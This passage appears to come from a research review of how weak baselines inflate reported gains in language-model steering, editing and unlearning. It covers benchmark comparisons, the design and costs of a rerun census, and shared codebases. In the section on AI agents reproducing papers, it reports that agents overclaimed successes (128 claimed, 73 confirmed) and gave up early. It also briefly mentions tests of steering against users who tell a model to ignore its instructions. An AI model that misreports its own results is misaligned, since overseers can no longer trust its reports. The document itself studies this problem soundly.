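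Prompting is also weak against users who tell the model to ignore its instructions, and steering can do better there. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules the model was supposed to obey and users who tried to talk it out of them. On Gemma-3-12B, a RePS-trained vector scored 0.870, and the prompt scored 0.427 in the better of its two placements. On the 27B model, the scores were 0.734 and 0.275. Larger models are better at following instructions, including those of an attacker. Without an attack, prompting kept a concept out of the text better than the vector did at every model size. Steering's advantage is therefore specific to adversarial use, and researchers who claim it have to include the attack in the comparison.

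Random features are the essential baseline for claims about what a feature represents, and prompting is nearly irrelevant. Suppose a researcher claims that an SAE feature represents baseball. If amplifying it makes the model write about baseball, and amplifying other features doesn't, the claim has good support even if a prompt would have produced more text about baseball and better sentences. The concept rating is a better measure here than the overall score, because the claim is not about fluency.

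Successful steering doesn't prove that a direction is the model's only representation of something, because quite different directions can evidently produce much the same behaviour. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. All seven kinds steered about equally well on average, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

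### Matching the baseline to the claim

A steering paper should include the simplest method that would refute its claim by scoring just as well.

| Claim | Competitor it needs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Steering is a better way to control the model | Prompting | Several wordings tried; fluency and relevance count |
| Steering makes better use of labelled examples | LoRA or other fine-tuning | Same examples, same tuning budget |
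| The new method finds a better direction | Difference in means and a plain trained vector | Same layers and strengths to choose from |
| The direction matters, not just the push | Several random directions | Same length, same choice of strengths |
| A feature represents a concept | Random features | Concept rating reported separately |
| Steering resists users who try to undo it | Prompting under the same attack | Scores without the attack also shown |

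All methods also need to be tested on the same concepts, with the same judge and averaging. Scores copied from another paper rarely meet that condition, so a paper that changes the concept list has to rerun every method it compares. By this standard, the finding that prompting beats SAEs for practical control holds up, because SAEs did worse than prompting even when Jørgensen and Hansen ran both on concepts chosen to suit the SAE. AxBench's ranking of SAEs below difference in means is much less secure, because nobody has yet compared well-chosen SAE features with a well-built difference vector on the same concepts.

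## Estimating how common inflated gains are

Nobody knows what share of the reported gains in steering, editing and unlearning is inflated. Finding out would take a study that selects papers by a fixed rule and checks the baselines in all of them or in a random sample. No such study appears to exist for any of the three fields.

The nearest thing to an estimate is a partial count by Chew and colleagues, who found that five of eight multimodal unlearning benchmarks gave every method identical settings. They did not measure how this affected scores. *Deep Unlearn* (2024), a benchmark of unlearning for image classifiers, notes that earlier work tends to compare methods at default settings, but it does not report how often. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) similarly describes steering practice as relying on custom implementations and manual tuning.

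### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

Dividing the number of known faulty baselines by the number of published reruns would probably overstate how common the problem is, because researchers are more likely to write up a rerun that overturns a result, and other people are more likely to notice it. Henderson and Brunskill (2018) warned in *Distilling Information from a Flood* that conferences and journals may reject systematic reviews for lack of novelty, especially when they confirm what is already known.

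Suppose that 20% of all reported gains are inflated and that researchers rerun 50 papers chosen at random. They find 10 inflated gains and 40 sound ones. If they publish 8 of the 10 and only 8 of the 40, half of the published reruns will report an inflated gain, although the true rate is one in five. (These numbers are invented. Nobody knows how many confirmations stay in a drawer.)

The papers that get scrutinized aren't a random sample either. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track for refutations and critiques, opens its list of contested work with a paper that won an Outstanding Paper award at the 2022 ICML conference. Famous papers attract scrutiny, and their baselines may be better or worse than those of other papers. Papers without public code mostly escape scrutiny, so the known cases could also understate the problem.

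The second bias comes from the re-evaluators' own interests. Yang and colleagues showed that older fine-tuning baselines were weak while proposing their own method, LocFT-BF, and Wu and colleagues included their own ReFT-r1 in AxBench. Both groups may well be right, but they had more reason to look for some faults than for others. Henderson and Brunskill point out that anyone proposing a method has an incentive to find conditions in which the baselines do poorly, so they suggest that baseline scores pooled from many papers would give roughly a lower bound on what those baselines can do.

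Evaluations by people without a competing method are more trustworthy in this respect. To compare entries with existing methods, for instance, the organisers of the first NeurIPS unlearning competition tuned the existing methods "optimistically" (*Are we making progress in unlearning?*, 2024). They chose whichever settings gave the highest final score, so that the older methods had a fair chance.

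### Reruns that confirmed the published numbers

Some reruns agree with the original results. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores on the three original models. In a smaller check, *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) ran ROME through EasyEdit on zsRE with Llama-2-7B and compared the scores with the library's published ones. Reliability was 0.962 against the published 0.925, generalisation 0.910 against 0.870, and locality 0.984 against 0.996. The researchers had changed ROME's learning rate, which may be why its reliability was slightly higher.

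Both checks confirm a method's own score but not its reported gain over other methods. Even a confirmed baseline score can be too low if the rerun uses the same badly tuned settings.

### Counts from other fields

In *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018) reviewed papers from another part of machine learning, supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. They screened 679 abstracts from the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) and found 121 eligible papers that proposed a new method. Of these, 55% reported a state-of-the-art baseline, 91% had no *uninformed* baseline, one that stands in for guessing, and only 3% made a formal statistical comparison between methods.

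In this review, Király and colleagues checked whether a baseline was present. They deliberately did not check whether it was implemented or tuned well, so a paper with a broken port of the best older method would have passed. In editing research, the unedited model's score is a close counterpart to their uninformed baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, did judge quality. They looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and compared its speed with a standard numerical method. A fair comparison had to follow two rules:

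- It compares the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, since a standard solver also runs faster when it can be less accurate.
- It uses a standard method that is efficient for the problem in question.

They found 82 papers, 76 of which claimed to beat the standard method. In 60 of those 76 (79%), the comparison broke at least one rule. Two were doubtful and 14 seemed sound. The sound comparisons tended to show smaller improvements, so an unusually large gain may be a reason to check the baseline.

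McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten results with a stronger baseline, which beat the machine-learning solver in seven of them. One solver went from 24 times faster than the standard method to 10 times slower. But they concentrated on highly cited papers and simpler problems, so seven in ten can't serve as an estimate for the field.

They also found evidence of selective reporting. Of the 76 papers that claimed a speed advantage, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. In a random sample of 60 papers on a technique that researchers know to be slower than standard methods, only 8% compared its speed or computing requirements with those methods in the abstract.

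The newest count comes from Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*. They took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, each of which had introduced a deep-learning method. The language model Claude Opus 5 then had to write a reasonable baseline for each task, without pretrained weights and with at most 30 minutes of running time on ordinary processors. They measured the result as

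strength = (b − t) / (m − t)

where b is the automatic baseline's score, m the published deep-learning score, and t the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the average. If the trivial predictor scores 50, the published method 90 and the baseline 88, the strength is 38/40, or 95%.

The median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks. Some baselines were not very simple, because the model could train neural networks and did so in 47 of 157 scored attempts. The task documentation often included the published score, and Ellington and colleagues compared the baselines against that score without rerunning the deep-learning method. All 36 source papers had public data, which may make them better than average.

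### Why these rates do not carry over

The finding that 79% of the fluid papers had weak baselines doesn't show that 79% of editing papers do. McGreivy and Hakim partly blame a lack of expertise, because machine-learning researchers were choosing among numerical methods that specialists in another field had developed over decades. Editing researchers compare their work with other editing methods, which they usually know well and can often run from public code. But they have to port those methods to each new language model, a step that numerical solvers don't need. The fluid study doesn't show which difference matters more.

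Of the other two studies, Király and colleagues counted missing baselines, and Ellington and colleagues asked whether a new baseline could replace a complicated model. Neither study measured b* − b, the amount by which an existing baseline fell short of what it could achieve. Both also used ordinary prediction tasks, with one score to maximise, whereas an intervention has to change one thing and preserve the rest.

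The fluid study's two rules still carry over to this research. Comparing methods at equal accuracy or running time resembles comparing unlearning methods at equal retention, as Wang and colleagues do. Requiring an efficient standard method as a baseline resembles requiring steering papers to test against prompting, or editing papers to test against breadth-first fine-tuning. A census of intervention papers could use similar rules without assuming it will find a similar percentage.

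### Designing a census

The first step is to choose a *sampling frame*, the list of papers to which the result will apply. It could contain every paper that proposes an intervention method for language models, reports a gain over at least one baseline, and appeared at one of three named conferences in a given year. The rate would then hold for those conferences and that year. Including preprints would cover more weak work, but the frame would take longer to assemble. McGreivy and Hakim built theirs by searching the publications of 258 researchers and all papers citing two key articles. A frame for editing research could start with the papers that cite ROME and MEMIT.

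The frame also has to specify which gain to examine in each paper. Otherwise, the investigators could choose the most suspicious row of a table. McGreivy and Hakim used the numerical comparison in the abstract if there was one, and otherwise looked in the conclusion, the introduction and the main text, in that order. For an intervention paper, the rule could be to compare the main result named in the abstract with its highest-scoring baseline.

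Next, two people independently fill in a coding sheet for every paper in the frame, or for a random sample if the frame is too large.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Origin of the baseline's code | Official code, shared library, the authors' own reimplementation, or a score copied from another paper |
| Models the code was written for | The model in the comparison, a close relative, or a different architecture |
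| Tuning budget | Number of settings tried for the baseline and for the new method, and the data used to choose |
| Reproduction of a known number | The published score and the score the authors obtained, if they tried |

Every item needs a "not stated" answer, because many papers won't include the information. Király and colleagues used a similar sheet and brought in a third reviewer when the first two disagreed on a paper. They still failed to agree on 2 of 123 papers.

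Two image-unlearning papers show what a coder would find. *Erase at the Core* (2026) used official code where it existed, reimplemented methods such as DELETE from their descriptions, and searched for good settings for every baseline. That answers the first item and part of the third. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) lists the settings, with 12 combinations for fine-tuning and 36 each for the baselines Bad Teacher and UNSIR. Fine-tuning has fewer settings to vary, so 12 combinations may be as thorough a search as 36. Coders should therefore record the numbers and judge fairness later.

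The coding sheet identifies papers at risk, but only reruns can show inflation. The investigators should draw the papers for rerunning at random, including papers whose sheets look perfect, and then work through the same steps for each:

1. Run the baseline as the paper's authors ran it and see whether the published score b comes back. If it doesn't, find out why before going on, since a changed library could otherwise pass for inflation.
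2. Check the baseline's code against its published formula, and reproduce a known number on a model it was written for.
3. Repair the port if necessary, and tune the baseline on validation data with the budget the new method had. Its score on the paper's own test is b*.
4. Record b* − b, even if it is zero or negative. Rerun the new method as well if it shares code with the baseline.

A small difference will appear almost every time, because scores vary between random seeds and a little more tuning usually helps. The investigators therefore need to decide in advance what counts as an inflated gain. They might require b* − b to exceed the variation between seeds and to be at least a quarter of the reported gain. They should also publish every difference, so that readers can apply other thresholds.

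Publishing the plan before the first rerun, and all results afterwards, would remove most of the selection bias. Researchers can now submit a census to NeurIPS, whose 2026 call for reproducibility papers explicitly welcomes confirmations of earlier results and studies of sets of related papers.

### What thirty reruns could establish

Suppose that 12 of 30 random reruns reveal an inflated gain. The estimated rate is 40%, but another 30 papers would have given a somewhat different figure. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible true rates, and works better for small samples than the usual textbook formula. For an observed share p in n reruns, its limits are

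[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.4 and n = 30, the middle of the interval is 0.411 and the limits lie 0.165 on either side, so it runs from about 25% to 58%. Singh used the same kind of interval for editing accuracy on 147 facts.

| Reruns | Inflated gains found | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| 30 | 12 | 25% to 58% |
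| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 300 | 120 | 35% to 46% |

Thirty reruns with a result like this would show that inflated gains are not rare. Comparing steering, editing and unlearning would take more reruns, because ten papers from each field would leave intervals as wide as the one in the first row.

The interval covers only sampling error, and papers that can't be rerun add further uncertainty. If 6 of the 30 papers can't be rerun and 12 of the other 24 have inflated gains, the share among all 30 could be anywhere from 40% (if none of the six has inflated gains) to 60% (if all do). Leaving the six out and reporting 50% would assume that papers with missing code have inflated gains as often as the others, which is doubtful.

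### What it would cost

Rerunning whole papers is expensive. In July 2026, SAI, an organisation co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, published an attempt to rerun the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that SAI estimated the median cost of a full rerun at about $8,900. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers SAI completed.

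A census needs only one baseline per paper, and intervention methods take relatively little computing. At the speed of Yang, Wang and colleagues' unlearning experiments, a search of 50 NPO runs on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 60 GPU-hours. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, price an hour on an H100, a high-end GPU, at $2, so each search would cost $120 and thirty would cost $3,600. Thirty final evaluations at $180 each, the amount Yüce and colleagues paid in judge fees, would add $5,400. The total of $9,000 is about SAI's median for a single paper. Slow editing methods would raise it, since 50 full runs of AlphaEdit on 3,000 facts would take more than 500 hours.

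Larger searches are possible too. *Deep Unlearn* trained 300 models per method to choose settings, in three sweeps of 100 trials. But for most census papers, the main expense would be skilled labour. If a researcher needs two weeks to understand, repair and tune one baseline, one baseline from each of thirty papers would take 60 weeks.

### Whether AI agents can do the reruns

AI agents could reduce that labour considerably, though the 2026 evidence suggests that people would still have to check their work. Salunkhe and colleagues had four agents each try once to reproduce a specific result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained weights. The best rate was 27% when the agent had to train the model and 15% when it had to write the code. A run cost $12.21 on average.

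These figures probably understate what agents can do now, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money, but the kinds of mistake are still informative. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent wrote its own version of the method and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Human researchers end up with bad baselines in the same way. Unsuccessful runs used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up early.

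Agents' own reports of success were unreliable. They claimed 128 reproductions, but a separate language model that inspected the logs and outputs confirmed 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 and having 27 confirmed.

Larger but less strict experiments found similar problems. Hugging Face ran a challenge in the summer of 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim and 23% had at least one falsified or contested claim. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. The 23% is not an error rate for ICML, because participants chose their own papers and the rules allowed a toy or synthetic substitute when the real experiment was infeasible.

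SAI's results need similar caution because many of the claims it failed to reproduce were never fully tested. Only 8 of its 105 completed reruns reproduced more than 80% of a paper's claims. For the median paper, SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims, or 42% to 50% after excluding experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware.

Training may improve agents at this work. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model, Faraday, to direct a coding agent in reproducing single figures from papers. A judge model preferred Faraday's work to both Claude Opus 4.8's and GPT-5.5's on 60% of tasks from scientific fields outside its training. But each attempt was limited to an hour and a seventh of a GPU, so the agent often had to shrink the experiment. Although a smaller experiment can support a paper's general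 claim, measuring b* − b requires running the full test on the same model.

Reading code may be easier to automate than rerunning it. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, took a random sample of 100 papers and could retrieve code for 87. Their system, AuditOwl, reported 609 discrepancies between papers and code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. Because its sample was random, the study is the best existing model for the coding stage of a census, but it did not measure how many discrepancies AuditOwl missed. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured detection in *Verifying the Verifiers* and found that the best language model caught 99% of errors in policy-evaluation papers with one error each, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier.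 That result does not show whether the model would notice two mismatched keys in an editing library, which the investigators could test by planting such errors in sound code.

In the reruns, an agent's mistakes would mostly bias the census toward undercounting inflated gains. To show that a gain is inflated, the agent has to produce a baseline that scores higher than the published one. If it writes a poor port and stops early, b* comes out too low and the reported gain looks fair. If it reaches a higher score, and a person confirms that it used the right test and did not tune on the answers, the old method can evidently do better than the paper reported. Agent reruns with human checks on every success would therefore tend to give a minimum for the number of inflated gains in the sample. Researchers could then work on the baselines that the agents failed to improve, starting with those that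 never ran properly.

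## Using and maintaining shared implementations

Shared implementations can prevent some weak baselines before publication, whereas a census would find them afterward. They help because researchers run older methods from one maintained codebase instead of writing their own versions. The codebase sets the training formula, the data, the scoring and how the model loads, but researchers still have to decide how many settings to try for each method and which competing methods to include.

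### What OpenUnlearning fixes

Early in 2025, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues released a shared codebase for unlearning, which they describe in *OpenUnlearning* (2025). The version they presented at NeurIPS 2025 has 13 methods, 16 metrics and more than 450 trained models for download. It covers three benchmarks: TOFU, MUSE (where a model must forget news articles or books) and WMDP (3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity).

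Before OpenUnlearning, each benchmark had its own code. NPO had one formula in the code for TOFU and another in the code for MUSE, and RMU was implemented only for WMDP. In OpenUnlearning, a researcher writes one training class and a short configuration file, and can then run the method on every benchmark. The shared code also handles details that often go wrong in a port, such as padding and the chat format. For Llama 3.2, the configuration fixes the date in the system prompt.

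*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce an earlier unlearning method for diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right. The earlier paper gave no learning rate for the unlearning stage, for its own method or any baseline. It also defined its text-overlap score as F1, while its scripts computed recall. If a model gives a correct five-word answer inside twenty words of text, recall is 1 but F1 is 0.4. A shared scorer would have prevented the mismatch between F1 and recall, but not the missing learning rates.

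Dorna and colleagues also changed TOFU. They trained new starting models because users had reported problems with the old ones, and they test on reworded questions instead of the training questions. TOFU scores from OpenUnlearning are therefore not directly comparable with those from the original paper.

### Testing the metrics

A weakness in a metric affects everyone who uses the shared scoring code, so Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on models whose knowledge they controlled. They trained 60 versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Half had learned the facts about 20 TOFU authors, some from reworded answers or biographies, and half had not. *Faithfulness* is the probability that a metric gives a higher knowledge score to a random model that had learned the facts than to a random model that had not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

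They then took models that seemed to have unlearned the facts and tried to bring the knowledge back in two ways:

- **Quantisation** stores the weights at lower precision, which should not teach the model anything. The robustness score is min(before/after, 1). If a metric's knowledge score rises from 0.2 to 0.4, its robustness is 0.5, because it had probably missed knowledge that was still there.
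- **Relearning** trains the model on the forget set again for one epoch. The robustness score is the rise in a model that never knew the facts, divided by the rise in the unlearned model, with a maximum of 1.

(The paper's text swaps the labels for "before" and "after" in the quantisation formula. Read literally, it would reward metrics that jump, contrary to the stated aim.)

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
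|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE (text overlap) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (by loss) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Exact memorisation is the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing. Truth ratio compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer. Membership inference uses a model's predictions to guess whether a text was in its training data.

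Extraction strength did best, but all these results come from one small model and one TOFU task. Yüce and colleagues also point out a flaw in the metric's definition. A model that reproduces an entire answer except for the last token scores 0, the same as a model that has forgotten everything.

### One set of models, two rankings

Dorna and colleagues used the codebase to compare eight methods on TOFU. They combined three scores with a harmonic mean. The memorisation score is higher when the model knows less about the forget set. The utility score covers other knowledge and fluency. The privacy score is high when membership inference gives about the same result on the unlearned model as on a reference model trained without the forget set.

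| Method | Memorisation | Utility | Privacy | Overall without privacy | Overall with privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.87 | 0.009 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
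| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Gradient difference falls from first place to last when the ranking includes privacy, because it made the forget answers so improbable that the model no longer resembled one that had never seen them. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model during training, rises from sixth place to first.

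The reference model was never trained on the authors, but it scores only 0.31 on memorisation because it still gets parts of the answers right. Its overall score without privacy should be about 0.47, though the paper gives 0.58, which seems to be the figure from the ranking with privacy. Six of the eight methods therefore beat the reference model, so the ranking without privacy rewards excessive forgetting. That may be acceptable for someone removing hazardous knowledge, but not for someone who wants to hide whose data the model was trained on.

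Dorna and colleagues allotted 27 tuning trials to each method, although the settings they list give 20 combinations for gradient difference and IdkNLL, 24 for SimNPO and 27 for the others. They chose the best trial by memorisation and utility alone, because in practice nobody would have the reference model that the privacy score requires. For gradient difference, this rule favours the most aggressive settings, which the final ranking then penalises. A gentler setting might have ranked higher, so its last place is weak evidence of how well the method can perform.

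The maintainers Dorna and Mekala are among the inventors of AltPO, one of the methods in the comparison. AltPO did not come first in either ranking, and the maintainers published the models so that others can apply different selection rules.

### How papers from 2026 use it

At least ten papers from 2026 use OpenUnlearning's code or settings. They aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how widely OpenUnlearning is adopted. The papers differ in a way that matters for baselines.

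Several papers use default or near-default settings. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) runs eleven baselines at the default learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for ten epochs, with one seed. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same learning rate and number of epochs for all training-based methods, but trains the extra model that task arithmetic requires for 20 epochs on TOFU and at ten times the learning rate on MUSE. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) uses one learning rate for most of its eleven methods. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) uses the library's default for one of its method settings. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) starts six methods from the same trained model, which removes one source of unfairness but doesn't tune the methods.

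Other papers search at least some settings. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) fixes the learning rate on TOFU but chooses among three on WMDP. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) follows the usual fixed settings on MUSE and tries six combinations of epochs and learning rate for its baselines on another dataset. On MUSE, *CurvDelta* (2026) tries three settings for gradient difference and six each for NPO and SimNPO. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang and colleagues took most of their baselines from the library and tried three learning rates. Yüce and colleagues ran the largest search, with 50 trials per method.

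*A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, from the end of 2025, has the most uneven tuning. On Llama models, it tries 11 strengths and 8 cut-offs for its own method, or 88 combinations if it crossed them all. It runs each competitor at a single setting, the OpenUnlearning default, although extra trials of the new method probably need no training because it uses smaller models to adjust the main model's output.

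In the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms archived in June 2025, the maintainers state that the standard scripts are "not tuned" and encourage users to tune their methods. In the maintainers' own untuned reference runs with 20 authors to forget, SimNPO had a forget quality below 10⁻¹⁹⁷ on both models tested, so a statistical test could easily tell it from the reference model. NPO reached 0.42 and 0.02. After tuning, SimNPO ranked first in the comparison that included privacy. The two evaluations use different metrics, but researchers who ran SimNPO only at its defaults could easily have dismissed it.

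Chew and colleagues say that using a shared configuration is common practice in text-only unlearning, but their GEMMU results show that it can be badly misleading in multimodal work. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) provides a shared codebase for multimodal models, with five benchmarks, eight models and twelve methods, and publishes its search ranges. Its controlled comparison covers ten methods on one task, so most combinations the code can run still lack a tuned reference result.

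### Tools for editing and steering

EasyEdit plays a similar role in model editing. Researchers have used it to run ROME, MEMIT, PMET, WISE and several forms of fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama and other models. It provides reference scores, including one for ROME on Llama-2-7B, so users can check that their installation works. Matching the ROME score doesn't show that the port reproduces ROME's original results, which are for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. EasyEdit may also support a model family without having tested settings for every size, as its maintainers' reply about the 14-billion-parameter Qwen showed.

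Plain "ROME" in EasyEdit may still use the mismatched keys, so authors should name the variant and the exact library version. Reviewers can then look up the two keys in that version.

EasyEdit2, the successor to EasyEdit, has separate modules for building steering vectors and for applying them. The pyvene library works at a lower level. The user selects part of a PyTorch model and specifies how to change its activations, so pyvene can support many architectures without including a tuned baseline for any of them. A researcher who uses it for steering still has to choose the layer, the token positions and the steering strength.

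AxBench's code is closer to a complete comparison because it includes data, scoring and competing methods, but its published results cover only two Gemma-2 models. A shared baseline can also become outdated. Anyone who kept AxBench's original training recipe for its plain trained vector would still be comparing against the weak version.

### Pooling baseline scores across papers

Even without a common codebase, researchers can check a baseline against the scores other papers report for it. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) presents a system that does this for graph learning, which makes predictions about networks such as molecules or linked web pages. By 15 October 2026, it had used language models to extract 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Its website shows each paper's results beside the best known ones.

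The simplest baseline for graph methods is a plain MLP, which uses each node's features and ignores the connections between nodes. On several older datasets, graph methods showed no benefit over it. In 57.3% of the papers that report results on one of these datasets, Cornell, the best known MLP score was higher than every other method's score in the paper. A new graph method could therefore outperform every method it was compared with on Cornell without showing that the graph was useful.

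Ritzert also looked for baselines that scored lower than they should. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one method had a significantly better score in another paper that was already available. The same was true of 16.8% of individual results. The rate per paper is much higher because each paper contains many results. If each result had an independent 16.8% chance of being weak, a paper with six results would have a 67% chance of containing at least one weak score.

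To measure how much a weak score matters, Ritzert calculated

|paper's score − best known score for that method| / |paper's score − best score for any method|

Suppose one paper reports a score of 70 for a baseline, another reports 76 for the same baseline, and the best method scores 80. The higher baseline score closes 60% of the gap between 70 and 80. For 38.5% of the weak scores, a better published score closed at least half the gap.

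These figures are only a rough measure of inflated gains, because the best of many published scores is partly due to luck and two methods with the same name may differ. Ritzert tested for statistical significance but did not correct for the large number of comparisons. In a check of ten papers, 99.2% of the extracted entries were correct, but the extraction system found only 63.9% of the entries it should have found, and the missing ones could include better baseline scores.

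A leaderboard for editing would need stricter matching than one for graph learning. The conflicting scores for LocFT-BF showed that the same baseline can score very differently under different prompts and scoring methods. Each entry would have to record the model, the number of edits, how many facts each update inserts, the prompt, the generation method and the baseline variant. Otherwise, the leaderboard would flag sound results as weak. An author could use these records to quickly spot that a baseline had scored 30 points higher elsewhere under the same conditions, and investigate before submitting.

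### Risks of shared code

A bug in a shared library can affect every paper that uses the library. But ROME's mismatched keys came from the official code, so separate copies of that code would have spread the error too, and each would have needed its own fix. Maintainers of a shared library can fix the error once and add an automatic test, such as checking that the edited matrix returns the intended value for the averaged key. The fix doesn't correct published results, so authors need to record which version they used.

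Defaults are a harder problem because using them takes no effort and looks neutral. The README's warning about untuned scripts evidently hasn't stopped papers from running baselines at default settings. Maintainers could publish two configurations for each method, one that reproduces the original paper and one tuned through a documented search on each supported model. They could also list the tuned version's search date and trial count, so users can see when it needs another search.

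Researchers may also fit new methods to the benchmarks that the library makes easiest to run. Yüce and colleagues' results suggest that success on TOFU is a poor guide to success elsewhere. They also tested methods on RWKU, which concerns real public figures, using a different model. Gradient difference's unlearning quality rose from 22.4 on TOFU to 45.2 on RWKU, while SimNPO's fell from 62.8 to 22.1 and DPO's fell from 44.5 to 0. Shared code makes a second benchmark easier to add, but researchers may still not run it. Reviewers could ask for at least one benchmark that the authors didn't use during development.

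Maintenance also takes time, and academics are rarely rewarded for it. EasyEdit's maintainers postponed the ROME repair because of a conference deadline. The original TOFU code is no longer maintained, and its archived README lists two people as maintainers of its replacement, OpenUnlearning. The NeurIPS paper gives them credit for building the library, but later bug fixes won't produce another paper. Other people can do some of the work, and Dorna and colleagues report at least five outside contributions of methods. Someone still has to review each contribution and keep it working as other software changes. Funders and conferences that depend on such libraries would do better to pay for that work than to assume volunteers will continue.

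### Other ways to protect a baseline

Researchers could ask a method's inventors to approve each port instead of relying on a library. The inventors know which settings matter and would probably notice quickly if a port applied the method at an unsuitable layer. But they may no longer work on the method, and they have an interest in rejecting any version that performs worse than its competitors. A fair arrangement would be to give them a few weeks to comment and publish their reply, without letting them veto the result.

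Reproduction tracks at conferences such as NeurIPS give people a reason to rerun old comparisons. These reruns usually happen only after a weak baseline has been published. They are best for checking influential results and correcting the reference scores in shared libraries.

Researchers can also fix a tuning rule before running the comparison by writing down the number of trials, the ranges, the selection score and what they will do if the best value lies at the edge of a range. The selection score belongs in the rule because, as the case of gradient difference shows, an equal number of trials doesn't help if the search optimizes something other than the measure used for the final ranking. For most new papers, the best protection is probably to combine a shared implementation, which reduces coding errors, with a tuning rule, which keeps researchers from trying only the implementation's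 default settings.

### A disclosure list for authors and reviewers

Authors can put the following list in an appendix, with one entry for each baseline. "Not known" is an acceptable answer and more useful than a blank.

| Item | What authors report | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the code | Official code, shared library, own reimplementation or copied score, with the exact version | Does the version include known repairs? |
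| Changes | Every change to layers, token positions, padding, training or scoring | Does the new model need a change that the list omits? |
| Reference number | One published score and the score obtained under the same conditions | Do they agree, and if not, why? |
| Search | Ranges, number of trials and computing time for every method, including the new one | Did only the new method get a search? Are any selected values at the edge of a range? |
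| Selection | The data and score used to choose settings and stopping points | Did the test data influence the choice? Does the score fit the final comparison? |
| Original and new model | The baseline's result on both, with the unchanged model's score beside it | Does the baseline fail only after the port? |

An entry can be short, as in this invented example for ROME: "We used r-ROME from EasyEdit and recorded the version. We changed the layer names for Llama-3. On GPT-2 XL, our CounterFact score was 89.0, and the published score is 89.2. We ran twelve trials over four layers and three learning rates, the same number as for our method, and chose the settings by overall score on 300 facts outside the test set. Llama-3 scored 24 before editing and 71 after."
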